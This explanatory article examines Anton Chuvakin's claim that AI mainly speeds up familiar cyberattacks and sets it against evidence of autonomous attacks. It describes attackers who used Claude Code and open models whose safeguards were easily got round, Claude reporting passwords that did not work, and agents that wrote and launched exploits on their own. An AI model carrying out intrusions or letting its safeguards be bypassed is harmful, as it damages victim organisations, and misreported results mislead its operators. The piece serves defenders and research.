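# Anton Chuvakin on attackers' use of AI: hype, evidence and the balance between attack and defence

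## Who Anton Chuvakin is and what the dispute is about

Anton Chuvakin is a computer-security specialist who works as an adviser at Google Cloud, the Google business that rents computing power and software to other organisations. Before that he spent eight years as an analyst at Gartner, a research firm whose reports companies read before they buy technology. He co-hosts Google Cloud's security podcast, keeps a blog, and often writes and speaks about AI, including how criminals and spies use generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech on request. He argues that AI mainly speeds up attacks that already work, that sound basic security still makes them less effective, and that defenders will gain more than attackers in the long run. Other specialists dispute all of these claims, and some of the evidence for their view comes from Google's own threat analysts.

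### Career and employer

Much of Chuvakin's work concerns how security teams deal with attackers who may already be inside their systems, by collecting computers' activity logs, searching them for signs of trouble, and responding. SANS's biography *Dr. Anton Chuvakin* lists books on managing logs and on the payment-card industry's security rules. He covered security operations, detection and response at Gartner, which he left as a research vice president in June 2019.

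The same biography credits him with the term "EDR", short for endpoint detection and response. An endpoint is a single computer on a network, such as an employee's laptop. In a Gartner blog post, Chuvakin (2013) proposed the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" for tools that mainly detect and investigate suspicious activity and its traces on endpoints. He chose "threat" because the tools look for more than malicious programs, and he put products that mainly block attacks in a separate category. Companies buy detection and response tools in case their outer defences fail. By 2015 the name had been shortened to EDR, which the industry still uses.

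Anton Chuvakin joined Google Cloud in July 2019, when it absorbed Chronicle Security, another Alphabet company, according to his Google Cloud biography, *Anton Chuvakin*. He works in the office of Google Cloud's chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for its security. In an interview with Witts (2026), *Google Cloud's Anton Chuvakin*, he said he mostly helps customers use the cloud and AI securely, and also does some advising of colleagues, some "evangelism" and a little research. The office sometimes helps prospective customers too, but he said it was "not part of any kind of sales channel".

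Chuvakin's employer, Google, sells both AI and security. On November 16, 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers and reports on their use of AI, published a new edition of its research. The same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post on the company blog, promoted Google AI Threat Defense, which runs on the company's Gemini models, as protection against autonomous attacks. Earlier that month, Pogorelec's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reported that Google Cloud was adding controls for AI agents to its CodeMender and Wiz security products.

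Google therefore stands to earn money both when customers fear attackers who use AI and when they trust AI to protect them. Chuvakin's advice to fix the basics first does little to sell a new product, and his relative calm about attackers who use AI does even less. But his optimism about what AI will do for defenders suits the company well, so that part of his position needs more support from people who have nothing to sell.

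### Three subjects under one heading

Chuvakin separates three meanings of "AI and security". The first is using AI for security, for example to sort the alerts that reach a security team. The second is securing AI itself, which means protecting the models, the data that went into them, and the permissions an organisation gives them. The third is attackers' use of AI, which he called "the bad guy with AI" in *RSA 2026* (2026), a post that Security Boulevard republished after that year's RSA Conference, the security industry's large annual trade show. The dispute over his views concerns this third subject.

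He drew the same division some months earlier in *250 Episodes of Cloud Security Podcast by Google* (2025), also on Security Boulevard, where the third item is "countering the AI-armed attacker". That post is a weak source on its own, because Chuvakin says in it that he had several AI tools draft the text and then "lightly curated it". But the later post repeats the division, so it is safe to treat the division as his.

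The three subjects get unequal attention. Chuvakin told Witts that vendors at the 2025 conference talked mostly about using AI for security, and that by 2026 securing AI had become the bigger topic, probably because companies had begun to deploy AI agents. An AI agent is a system that takes actions with software tools over many steps to reach a goal. It can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because an agent with access to a company's customer database can change or leak its records.

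Real cases can also fit more than one category. Mandiant (2026), the Google business that investigates break-ins, describes an intruder who took over a programmer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the intruder had tampered with, and a self-spreading program then reached about 100 of the company's code repositories. Mandiant classifies the case as attackers' use of AI, but in Chuvakin's scheme it belongs at least as much under securing AI, because the AI was the victim's own. Counts of "AI attacks" can differ a good deal depending on how researchers classify such cases.

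### An ordinary intrusion

The argument about AI depends on what attackers already do without it. Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a food wholesaler with two hundred employees.

The criminal starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before or during an attack, such as who handles the invoices, what software the firm runs, and which of its computers anyone on the internet can reach. Much of this information is public but tedious to collect. A language model can read and sort it quickly, for a thousand firms as easily as for one.

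The attacker next needs a way in, such as phishing, which means tricking people by message or phone call into giving up access, money or information. For example, an accounts clerk receives a message that seems to come from the payroll provider and types a password into a fake page. Generative AI can write that message in fluent Dutch or Japanese, tailor it to the clerk's job, or imitate a manager's voice on the phone. Attackers may also get in without fooling anyone. In 2023 they took data on 6.9 million customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe by trying passwords that people had reused from other sites. SANS (2026), a training organisation for security professionals, noted that investigators found the company had not required a second proof of identity at login.

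The criminal could also break in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The code or method that uses it is called an exploit. Software makers issue updates to fix vulnerabilities, and installing those updates is called patching. Once an update is out, the wholesaler needs to install it before somebody exploits the flaw. According to Mandiant, exploited vulnerabilities have for six years running been the most common way into the organisations whose break-ins it studies. AI can help the criminal find flaws and write exploits, and it can help the software maker find the same flaws first.

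Patching in time is harder than it sounds. In July 2026 Microsoft's monthly update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, three times June's record of 206. Attackers were already exploiting three of them. SANS reported that the update clashed with software on some Dell computers and made them shut down, so Microsoft held it back from those machines. Firms that delay patches often fear this kind of breakage. Prompt patching also cannot prevent the first attacks on a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists, so the wholesaler then depends on its other defences.

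Some attackers exploit misconfigurations, which are insecure setups by a system's owner, such as storage that anyone can read. The software itself may have no flaw for its maker to patch. In July 2026, security agencies from more than a dozen countries warned that Russian intelligence officers were getting into critical infrastructure through poorly configured and vulnerable routers. AI can speed up the search for such mistakes for both attackers and owners.

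Once inside, the criminal may install malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. A recent example, CrashStealer, is disguised as Apple's crash-reporting tool and collects saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. AI can help write malware or alter it so that security products don't recognise it. The criminal uses stolen passwords to move from the clerk's laptop to the servers, then copies the customer files, locks the originals and demands payment. AI can also help pick out the valuable documents. The damage may spread beyond the firm. When the Japanese refrigerated-transport company Nichirei disconnected systems after a break-in in July 2026, KFC restaurants in Japan ran short of ingredients.

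In all of these cases, a person decides what to do next and uses AI to help with some steps. An attacker could instead give an AI agent the goal and the tools and let it proceed. If the agent chooses and carries out most of the steps without human direction, the attack is autonomous.

The wholesaler has several chances to stop the intrusion. The clerk may report the message, a second login check may make the stolen password useless, or EDR software may flag the laptop's odd behaviour. Security specialists call the steps of an attack a "kill chain", because breaking any link can stop it. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this point to Chuvakin in an exchange that Rosenblatt (2026) edited for *How AI can boost defenders*. Schneier counted seven steps in the standard version and thought AI could strengthen the defence at each one.

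### The two questions

One disputed question is whether AI only speeds up familiar attacks or makes them different in kind. Chuvakin leans heavily towards speed, and in the Security Boulevard post on RSA he says he worries about "the acceleration of the inevitable". The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), by his colleagues in Google Threat Intelligence Group, puts more weight on a change in how attackers work. It describes attackers moving from typing requests into a chatbot to running groups of AI agents that act on their own, and states in its subtitle that this activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold".

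The two descriptions can both be true, since an autonomous agent may do nothing except phish people and exploit old flaws very fast. The positions differ in their practical consequences. If AI only adds speed, an organisation that patches promptly, configures its systems properly and checks logins carefully remains hard to break into, although it has less time for each task. If AI instead gave ordinary criminals a stream of zero-days, or let them run thousands of patient, skilled intrusions at once, many organisations that did the basics well would be broken into, and Chuvakin's advice would no longer be enough. Evidence about who gets broken into and how would therefore do more to settle the dispute than evidence about how much AI the attackers used.

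The other question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Chuvakin expects defenders to come out ahead in the long term. That leaves open how long the long term is and which defenders he means. A large cloud company can start using AI on its own code right away, but the food wholesaler has to wait for its suppliers to issue fixes and then find someone to install them.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Even if attacks stayed entirely familiar, the attacker could still have the advantage if there were too many for security teams to handle. AI could also make zero-days far easier to find and still favour the defender, if software makers found and fixed most of them before anyone else found them.

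### What Chuvakin says and what he asks

The best evidence of Chuvakin's opinions is in signed posts on his blog, "Anton on Security", and in interviews where he answers questions himself. *Anton's Security Blog Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026), an index of his past work on Security Boulevard, lists mostly pieces on security operations and cloud security. Nearly all the titles under its "AI security" heading deal with protecting AI systems or governing employees' use of them, and none is about attackers who use AI. His views on that subject come mostly from passages in pieces about something else, often written as jokey trade-show commentary. They are an experienced observer's judgements, with few measurements to support them.

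The podcast needs more care as a source. Chuvakin hosts the Cloud Security Podcast by Google with Timothy Peacock, a product manager at Google Cloud. In their launch announcement, *New Cloud Security Podcast by Google is here*, they promised listeners "conventional wisdom questioned", and they wrote the notes for the first episodes largely as lists of questions. The format has lasted, and Talks.co's listing for *Cloud Security Podcast by Google* reaches episode 274 in April 2026, with a handful of episodes on attackers' use of AI.

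One of these is *EP255 Separating Hype from Hazard* (2025), an episode of Cloud Security Podcast by Google about autonomous hacking, with Heather Adkins of Google as the guest. The episode's notes include questions about whether AI agents can really find and exploit zero-days without human help, why this might not happen, and what the worst case would be, with a global infrastructure collapse as one suggestion. If these questions were read as opinions, some would make Chuvakin seem an alarmist and others a sceptic. His question to Schneier about whether attackers or defenders would gain does not state a belief either, although he opened it by praising Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities.

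Since July 2026 he has also been an editor of SANS's *NewsBites Cyber Security News*, a twice-weekly summary of security news with comments by specialists. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, announced the appointment and wrote that he does not always agree with Chuvakin but that Chuvakin always makes him think. The comments run to a few sentences each, and the editors sometimes answer one another. In an August issue (SANS, 2026), one editor granted that "Anton" had raised a fair question about the limits of legislation, and replied that rules can set expectations but cannot configure a firewall. Such short comments can show Chuvakin's position on a news item, but they seldom give his reasons.

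## Chuvakin's case: AI speeds up familiar attacks

Chuvakin gives his fullest account of attackers' use of AI in two paragraphs of his Security Boulevard post on RSA 2026. He leaves some steps of the argument unstated.

### The argument of the RSA post

Chuvakin says the real fear is "the acceleration of the inevitable", rather than the "Bad Guy with AI" or a future "Bad AI". If an organisation's security was bad before AI, it will still be bad afterwards, and attackers will exploit it sooner. He assumes that somebody would eventually have found the organisation's open storage or forgotten server even without AI.

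He then predicts that the average time attackers need to break in will fall further and that the chance of a break-in will rise. He thinks the second effect matters more. If the chance can rise, a break-in is not strictly inevitable. Faster attacks could raise it if owners sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, because a faster attacker is more likely to arrive before the fix.

His remedy, which he calls "boring", is to get the fundamentals right. He argues that AI will not help an attacker exploit a cloud misconfiguration that does not exist, or find anything in an application with no obvious holes. He adds that AI can help defenders with the fundamentals too. He thinks AI will end "luck-based security". He does not define the phrase, but it fits organisations that have weaknesses and have escaped so far because nobody has looked.

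Chuvakin was concerned about misconfiguration long before attackers had AI. In his post *RSA (“RSAI”) Conference 2024 Powered by AI with AI on Top* (Security Boulevard, 2024), he wrote that cloud security problems were configuration and identity problems, as they had been in 2014. (Identity here means who can log in and what they may do.) In its M-Trends report on the break-ins it investigated during 2025, Google's Mandiant (2026) found that attackers who used AI still relied on fundamental security gaps. This finding from people who study real intrusions gives Chuvakin some support, although they also work for Google.

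### A worked example

The following example is not Chuvakin's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company accidentally leaves a storage folder open to the public and takes 30 days to notice and close it. Attackers take 200 days on average to find a flaw of this kind and are equally likely to find it on each day it stays open, so their daily chance is about 1 in 200. The chance that they miss it for all 30 days is 0.995^30, or about 86%. The exact formula for the chance that they find it is 1 − e^(−30/200), where e is about 2.718, which gives 14%.

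Suppose AI makes discovery five times as frequent, so attackers need only 40 days on average. The chance of discovery becomes 1 − e^(−30/40), or about 53%. Faster searching has both effects Chuvakin describes: it shortens the time to discovery and makes discovery more likely. If the company closes the folder in 6 days instead of 30, the chance returns to 14%, or 1 − e^(−6/40). If the company never makes the folder public, the chance is zero however fast attackers search.

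The example also clarifies what "luck-based security" means. At the old search speed, a company that makes one such mistake a year, and takes 30 days to fix it each time, has about a 47% chance of going five years without being discovered. At the new speed, that chance falls to about 2%, even if the company's habits don't change. A company with dozens of these flaws was almost certain to be discovered anyway, so AI mostly makes that happen sooner. The chance of discovery rises most for fairly careful companies that make occasional mistakes, and Chuvakin's remark about bad security getting worse faster does not really describe them.

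The factor of five is arbitrary, and Chuvakin gives no figure. Finding the folder may not lead to a break-in, since an attacker may see nothing in it worth stealing.

### Fixing flaws faster

Some specialists now recommend dealing with software vulnerabilities in roughly six days. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to deal with two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint and two weeks to deal with another Microsoft flaw. The SANS newsletter that reported these deadlines also carried an editor's suggestion that organisations patch their most critical applications within seven days and most other systems sooner. Many owners are much slower. SANS reported that in August CISA added a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities even though Oracle had fixed it in January.

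Chuvakin doubts that many organisations can speed up this much. In *Breaking the Patch Sound Barrier* (Security Boulevard, April 2026), he returned to an idea from his Gartner years that every organisation has a maximum patching speed, given the systems it runs, and that extra effort beyond that point achieves nothing. He blames old systems and the habits around them. For example, a database administrator may allow updates only twice a year, and industrial equipment and network devices often get none. He says AI has made it faster to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, while repairs in such places are no faster than before.

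He illustrates the result with made-up numbers. An organisation has a million vulnerabilities, 1,000 of them risky, and enough staff to fix the risky ones. AI then raises the total to ten million and the risky ones to 5,000. The staff work as hard as before and still fix 1,000, so 4,000 risky vulnerabilities stay open.

This changed his advice. He used to tell clients to rank their vulnerabilities and fix the dangerous ones first, and he disliked policies that allowed a flat 30 days for everything. He now says ranking tools "won't save you", because even the dangerous vulnerabilities are too numerous. He wants organisations to scrap systems they cannot patch quickly and safely, accept automatic updates everywhere, and build applications whose underlying machines are easy to replace. When none of that is possible, they should "assume you can't patch" and reduce the risk in other ways, such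 as cutting the system's connections, keeping less data on it, or dropping the business process that depends on it.

So the fundamentals can be expensive. A small firm might manage with a web browser and rented software, but a factory cannot easily scrap the computers that run its machines, and Chuvakin says his suggestions do not apply to everybody. He recommends a world of "SaaS and Chromebooks" (SaaS is software that customers use over the internet) and cites the Chrome browser as proof that automatic updates can work. These suggestions also suit his employer, Google, which makes Chrome, created Chromebooks and sells cloud services. The advice may still be right, but it is less impartial than a plain call to fix the basics.

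### Having no flaws to find

The other way to keep the chance of discovery low is to have no security holes. This is close to a tautology, and Chuvakin seems to know it, since he follows the remark about applications with "Magic!". The claim is useful only if ordinary organisations can come close to having none, and there are several reasons to doubt that they can.

Owners do not know about all the holes in their systems. Chuvakin wrote that an application should have no *obvious* exploitable holes, but what is obvious depends on who is looking. In the July issue of SANS's newsletter, one editor warned that AI can chain together vulnerabilities that look minor on their own. A system might therefore pass a sensible human review and still be open to an AI-assisted attacker. Defenders can search their own systems in the same way, as Chuvakin's aside that AI can help with the fundamentals suggests,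 but he does not say how far this would close the gap with attackers.

Organisations also depend on code that they did not write and cannot inspect. N-able sells a password manager called Passportal to firms that run other companies' computers. In 2026 the researcher James Arnott reported that Passportal's browser extension could expose all of a customer's stored passwords to any website the customer visited, for up to 100 days. According to Arnott, N-able fixed the flaw within 24 hours of his report. Until then, even customers who followed all the standard advice, including using a password manager, could have been exposed. Arnott found the flaw with an automated pipeline, according to SANS, and attackers can build such pipelines too.

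Chuvakin's own evidence raises the same difficulty. He predicts that the chance of a break-in will rise, and his only evidence is a bracketed mention of that week's supply-chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with software or services that their victims already trust. He does not say whether AI played any part in those attacks, or explain how getting the fundamentals right would have protected the victims, who may have configured their own systems well.

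Chuvakin comes closest to answering this when he advises assuming that patching will fail. He was writing about old systems, but the advice also applies to a tampered program. If the program can reach only a small part of the network, and the company keeps little data there, the intruder gains less. This is a weaker promise than the one in the RSA post, because the attacker still gets in and the company only limits the damage.

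Some attacks need no software flaw. In the summer of 2026 the security company Group-IB described ClickLock Stealer, a program for Apple computers that had victims in 33 countries. Its operators tricked people into pasting and running a command on their own machines. SANS's summary of Group-IB's account does not mention AI. But language models persuade people cheaply, and an owner cannot make every employee refuse plausible instructions.

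Still, the argument is sound for a large class of attacks. The agencies that warned about Russian intelligence officers and routers in July 2026 described very old mistakes. One SANS editor wrote that testers had used the same tricks in 1999. Fixing such mistakes helps against attackers whether or not they use AI. How much it helps overall depends on what share of break-ins start that way, which Chuvakin does not estimate.

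### Phishing, malware and reconnaissance

On particular uses of AI, Chuvakin has mostly asked questions. The notes from Cloud Security Podcast (2024) for episode 171 list questions for Elie Bursztein, who leads cybersecurity research at Google DeepMind. *EP268 Weaponizing the Administrative Fabric* (Chuvakin, 2026) lists questions about the 2026 M-Trends report for Kelli Vanderlee and Scott Runnels of Mandiant.

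The M-Trends episode included a question about what phishing advice would work at scale for teams worried about phone calls and AI-cloned voices. The wording implies that the worry is common but does not show whether Chuvakin shares it. He does not discuss AI-assisted phishing in any of his RSA posts from 2023 to 2026.

His argument about misconfiguration can extend to phishing, up to a point. A company cannot make its staff impossible to fool, but it can choose a login method that a fooled employee cannot give away, such as a passkey stored on a phone. Attackers can get round weaker login checks. In the 2024 attack on Transport for London, which cost the authority £29 million, the intruders bought stolen login details and used them to reset the second login check. They needed a few tries, according to an editor at SANS.

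Chuvakin's questions about malware changed between the two episodes. In 2024 the hosts asked Bursztein how nervous he was about criminals' use of generative AI, and named WormGPT and PoisonGPT, then well-known examples of malicious language models. In 2026 they asked how to defend against malware "lazy" enough to use the victim's own AI tools for reconnaissance, taking for granted that such malware exists. Chuvakin has not said in his RSA posts how much either kind of malware worries him.

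That question is also the only one in the two episodes that mentions reconnaissance. On this topic, though, his signed writing does contain an opinion, since searching for misconfigured systems is a form of reconnaissance. When he says that AI will shorten the time to a break-in, he must partly mean that attackers will find weak systems sooner.

Vulnerabilities are the one part of the subject on which Chuvakin has clearly become much more definite. In the 2024 episode, the hosts said some people were "freaking out" about language models finding zero-days and asked Bursztein whether the risk was real. In the April 2026 post, Chuvakin stated that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits had both become faster, though he gave no measurements.

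### His comments for SANS

Chuvakin's early comments for SANS, which began in July 2026, do not show another change of mind. The first comment on Microsoft's record July update is probably his. Its writer expected many people to shout that a "vulnerability apocalypse" had arrived, but preferred to wait for clear increases in both exploitation and the damage from incidents. In the notes for the podcast's review of RSA 2026, *EP269 Reflections on RSA 2026*, Chuvakin (2026) also listed the question of whether an "AI vulnerability apocalypse" was coming soon, but the notes do not record the hosts' answer.

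If the July comment is his, it is calmer than his April post. In April he reasoned that risk must rise when dangerous vulnerabilities outnumber the people who can fix them. The July comment calls for evidence that attackers are using the extra vulnerabilities and doing more harm with them. The two positions are compatible because vulnerabilities do no harm unless someone exploits them.

However, evidence of damage comes only after victims have been harmed. Another editor in the same issue of SANS's newsletter suggested tracking how many of the 600 or so flaws acquired working, public exploit code. That would give an earlier warning, but the editor still told readers to patch immediately.

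The August comment on legislation is certainly Chuvakin's. After a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days, he asked whether any legislation had ever "measurably and immediately reduced cyber risk". The comment is not about AI, but it contains the same demand for measurement. Both comments date from his first two months as an editor, so they cannot show whether the events of the autumn changed his views.

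### His warnings about hype

Chuvakin has reviewed the RSA Conference on his blog for many years, and nearly all his complaints about AI there concern products for defenders. In Security Boulevard's *RSA 2023* (2023), he found fewer AI slogans than people had predicted and guessed that vendors had printed their materials before the excitement about language models began. He called generative AI "a micro game changer", meaning it would change many small tasks in security work without transforming the whole. His example was a Google tool that explains suspicious scripts to people who could not work them out themselves. He also made fun of a vendor that proposed to "fight AI with AI".

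A year later he was more generous. AI had spread to every booth. Others found this annoying, but he saw it as a "healthy sign" that vendors were looking for uses.

Chuvakin was less patient by the next conference. In *RSA 2025*, Chuvakin (2025) accused many vendors of AI washing, or marketing a product as AI-based when AI adds little or nothing to it. He looked for AI agents that brought security teams real benefits and did not find "even a single robust one". He also borrowed a distinction from Eric Foster of the security company Tenex.AI. A problem is "AI addressable" if AI can help but people still do much of the work, and "AI solvable" if AI can deal with it completely. Most of what he saw was only addressable, though he told readers to ask him again after RSA 2026.

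At that conference, he saw vendors ranging from those quietly using AI for valuable work to those who had merely added the word "agents" to an old product description. He advised buyers to "demand the data". A vendor who says AI improves a firewall should be able to say how, where and by how much. If the vendor has no figures, he wrote, the buyer must assume the claim is not credible.

Several of these warnings carry over to claims about attackers:

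- **AI washing.** A report can call an attack "AI-powered" when the criminal used a chatbot to correct the spelling of an email. The useful question is which steps AI performed and whether the attack would have worked without it.
- **Addressable or solvable.** AI may help with every stage of an intrusion while a skilled person still chooses the targets and rescues the attempt when it stalls. An attack like that is not autonomous.
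- **Demand the data.** A claim that AI has made attacks worse needs a comparison with earlier years, in numbers of break-ins or in losses. The July comment in the SANS newsletter asks for this kind of evidence.

Chuvakin has only occasionally directed his scepticism at threats themselves. In the 2023 post he captioned a picture "Stop Glorifying Threat Actors, People!" and said no more about it. In the December 2025 episode with Heather Adkins, the hosts asked how much talk of an "AI Hacking Singularity" was exaggeration meant "to shock the complacent", according to the notes from Cloud Security Podcast (2025). In his RSA 2026 post, he picked out as a "key quote" a warning in the other direction, from another attendee who was surprised at how relaxed people seemed about the coming wave of vulnerabilities and industrialised attackers. He neither endorsed nor disputed it.

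Chuvakin's rule of counting a lack of figures against a product works badly for threats. A vendor can measure its own product, but attackers do not publish their results, and victims often keep quiet. Nichirei, the Japanese transport company, withheld details of its July 2026 break-in to avoid further damage. Missing data is therefore much weaker evidence against a threat, and a CISO who treated it as equally strong could be caught unprepared.

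Chuvakin's forecast also falls short of his standard. He thinks the rising chance of a break-in matters more than the falling time it takes, but he says this is just his opinion and gives no figures for either. To test this, researchers would need to compare how often attackers broke into similar organisations before and after AI tools became common.

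## Whether AI has changed the kind of attack: the opposing case and the evidence

Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, where Chuvakin also works, makes the opposing case in an essay with Gadi Evron, a security entrepreneur, and Bruce Schneier. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that AI agents can now carry out attacks by themselves and that this "is going to change everything".

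### Rare skills made cheap

The essay says AI can improve an attack's speed, scale, scope and sophistication. It does not define these terms, but the food wholesaler can illustrate them. Speed means finishing the intrusion in hours instead of weeks, and scale means attacking a thousand wholesalers at once. Scope means that one agent can handle every stage, from finding a way in to writing the ransom demand. Sophistication means doing things that used to take an expert. An agent that excels in only one of these is already useful, and the essay predicts that agents will eventually excel in all four.

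Speed and scale fit Chuvakin's account of faster attacks on familiar weaknesses, so the argument for a change in kind rests on scope and sophistication. Few people can find an unknown flaw, write an exploit for it and move through a network unnoticed, so most firms have never faced such an attacker. If AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities", as the essay puts it, an ordinary criminal could attack the wholesaler with skills its defences were never meant to withstand.

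In the essay, Adkins, Evron and Schneier also think that two assumptions behind much security practice are no longer true: that defenders have some time to patch after a vulnerability becomes public, and that attackers cannot exploit a flaw if its finder withholds the details. They cite researchers who, in September 2025, quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information.

Much of their evidence comes from lawful research. The AI company XBOW, for example, reported more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months and reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a service where researchers report flaws. That shows what AI can do, but not how often criminals use it. The essay's most striking criminal case came from Anthropic, which in August 2025 described an extortionist who used its Claude model to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much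 money to demand. The essay ends more cautiously than it begins, calling its forecasts "speculations" and allowing that attacks may not develop as feared.

When Adkins came on the podcast in December 2025, Chuvakin and Peacock asked about exaggeration, but also whether average attackers would have autonomous tools within six to twelve months and what the AI equivalent of Metasploit would be, according to the notes from Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025). Metasploit is a widely available toolkit of ready-made exploits used by both security testers and criminals. The notes list only the questions, so the essay is a better guide to Adkins's views.

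### A sceptic who goes further than Chuvakin

Marcus Hutchins doubts even the milder claim that AI is what makes attacks faster. In 2017 he stopped WannaCry, a worm that copied itself from computer to computer and locked victims' files. *Machine Speed is a lie*, which he wrote as MalwareTech in September 2026, sets out his case.

He argues that attackers automated their work long before language models. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems by January 2021, searched victims' inboxes for messages they had not answered and sent malicious replies in their names. Fairly personal phishing was therefore already automated before ChatGPT existed.

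After ransomware criminals get into one computer, they still search mostly by hand for the passwords that open the rest of the network. Vendors who warn of "machine speed" usually mean that AI will automate this search. Hutchins thinks a simple script could already do it on most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered because they succeed often enough without one.

The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get beyond the first computer they broke into, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike suggests that AI is part of the reason attackers have become faster, but Hutchins points out that the times were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If Hutchins is right, Chuvakin's advice about basic security still stands, but in his forecast he attributes to AI a trend that has other causes.

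Hutchins recommends defences that need no AI, such as Windows features that protect stored passwords from intruders, and automatic isolation of any computer that shows clear signs of password theft. He adds that an attacker with a zero-day still lands on a machine the defender controls, and must then act in ways the defender can detect. This supports Chuvakin's advice to limit the damage where patching fails.

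The comparison with worms is imperfect, though, because an AI agent can try something else when its first attempt fails. WannaCry spread through a single flaw in a file-sharing system, so organisations that had fixed it were safe from the worm.

Hutchins also compares the cost of using AI with the cost of hiring people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders, yet the model took it over in only 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and concluded that a criminal could easily hire people for that money.

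### Phishing, reconnaissance and malware

The earliest systematic evidence supports the sceptics. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* summarises a January 2025 study in which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) examined how attackers used language models such as Google's Gemini. State-backed groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used the models to fix code, research vulnerabilities and develop tools. The groups mostly failed to get round the safeguards or gain new offensive abilities. GTIG concluded that AI was primarily a "productivity multiplier".

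Phishing has changed the least in kind since then. In early 2025 attackers were using AI to draft messages in several languages. By February 2026 Google was describing groups that used it to build rapport with their victims, and in May Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had moved from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use across their work. More and better messages make phishing more effective, but Emotet's forged replies already exploited trust between people who knew each other.

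The gain in speed is easier to see in reconnaissance. During the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran AI agents there to find vulnerable targets. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign in under six hours, at a scale more typical of larger groups. The agents captured thousands of login details from other organisations and dealt with errors as they arose. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers thought the campaign's speed and the agents' independence mattered, since the techniques were old. GTIG also found an attacker's server with an AI reconnaissance system that had sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

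The evidence on malware is more mixed. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that requested commands from a language model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described that program, which it called PROMPTSTEAL, and another called PROMPTFLUX in November 2025. Malware of this type can generate or disguise parts of its code as it runs, which could make it harder to recognise, but GTIG called the technique "still nascent". Some reports were wrong. News sites and vendors spent weeks discussing PromptLock as "the first AI-powered ransomware", but Hutchins notes that it was a New York university's research project and that nobody had used it in an attack.

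Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that analysts increasingly see hackers build new malware for each victim. This change is less dramatic but may matter more, because investigators have long identified attackers by the tools they reuse, and that becomes harder if every attack uses new ones.

### Autonomous attacks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic judged that the group was working for the Chinese state and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group relied mostly on freely available testing tools.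 Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. The attack was autonomous in that the agent carried out most of the steps, but skilled people chose the targets and built the system around it.

Other attackers soon needed less skill. During 2026 they took up free programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and guide it through an intrusion. These programs were originally made for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone try to break into its own systems. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an FBI alert of November 13 about one of them, ARTEX. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. ARTEX is plausibly the AI Metasploit the podcast hosts had asked about, and it arrived within the period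 their question covered.

Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without suggesting how. Ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited a common type of website flaw. The agent supplied what the essay calls "commodity" expertise, though at a modest level. Many of these groups use older open models, which anyone can download and run. Loui called these models' safeguards "easy to overcome".

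GTIG's report of November 16, 2026 went further. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains how the attackers' system, which GTIG called "exploit_agent", worked. Several AI agents compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Data on the attackers' server suggested they were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

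Otto describes this as an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the sentence he quotes from GTIG covers only finding and exploiting the vulnerability. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to websites, and Otto does not establish whether AI ran those too. The system was labelled a "pilot" in one of the attackers' files, and Otto does not say how many victims there were.

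Both sides can cite this case. The system attacked flaws that software makers had just fixed, so a website whose owner updated it immediately was safe. As of September, GTIG had not seen anyone use a fully automatic system to find and exploit zero-days against real targets, and exploit_agent was not such a system either. But turning an update into a working exploit has usually been a job for specialists, and this system did it without a specialist operating it. Adkins, Evron and Schneier had predicted something close to this a year earlier.

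The automation also produced a lot of junk. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October 21 fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

Google's descriptions of these attacks vary in tone. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, describes "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". But Markovic quotes Google's November report as finding that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still using stolen passwords and unpatched systems, while speed and scale create a new problem for defenders. The second description is very close to Chuvakin's.

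### The British agency's judgement

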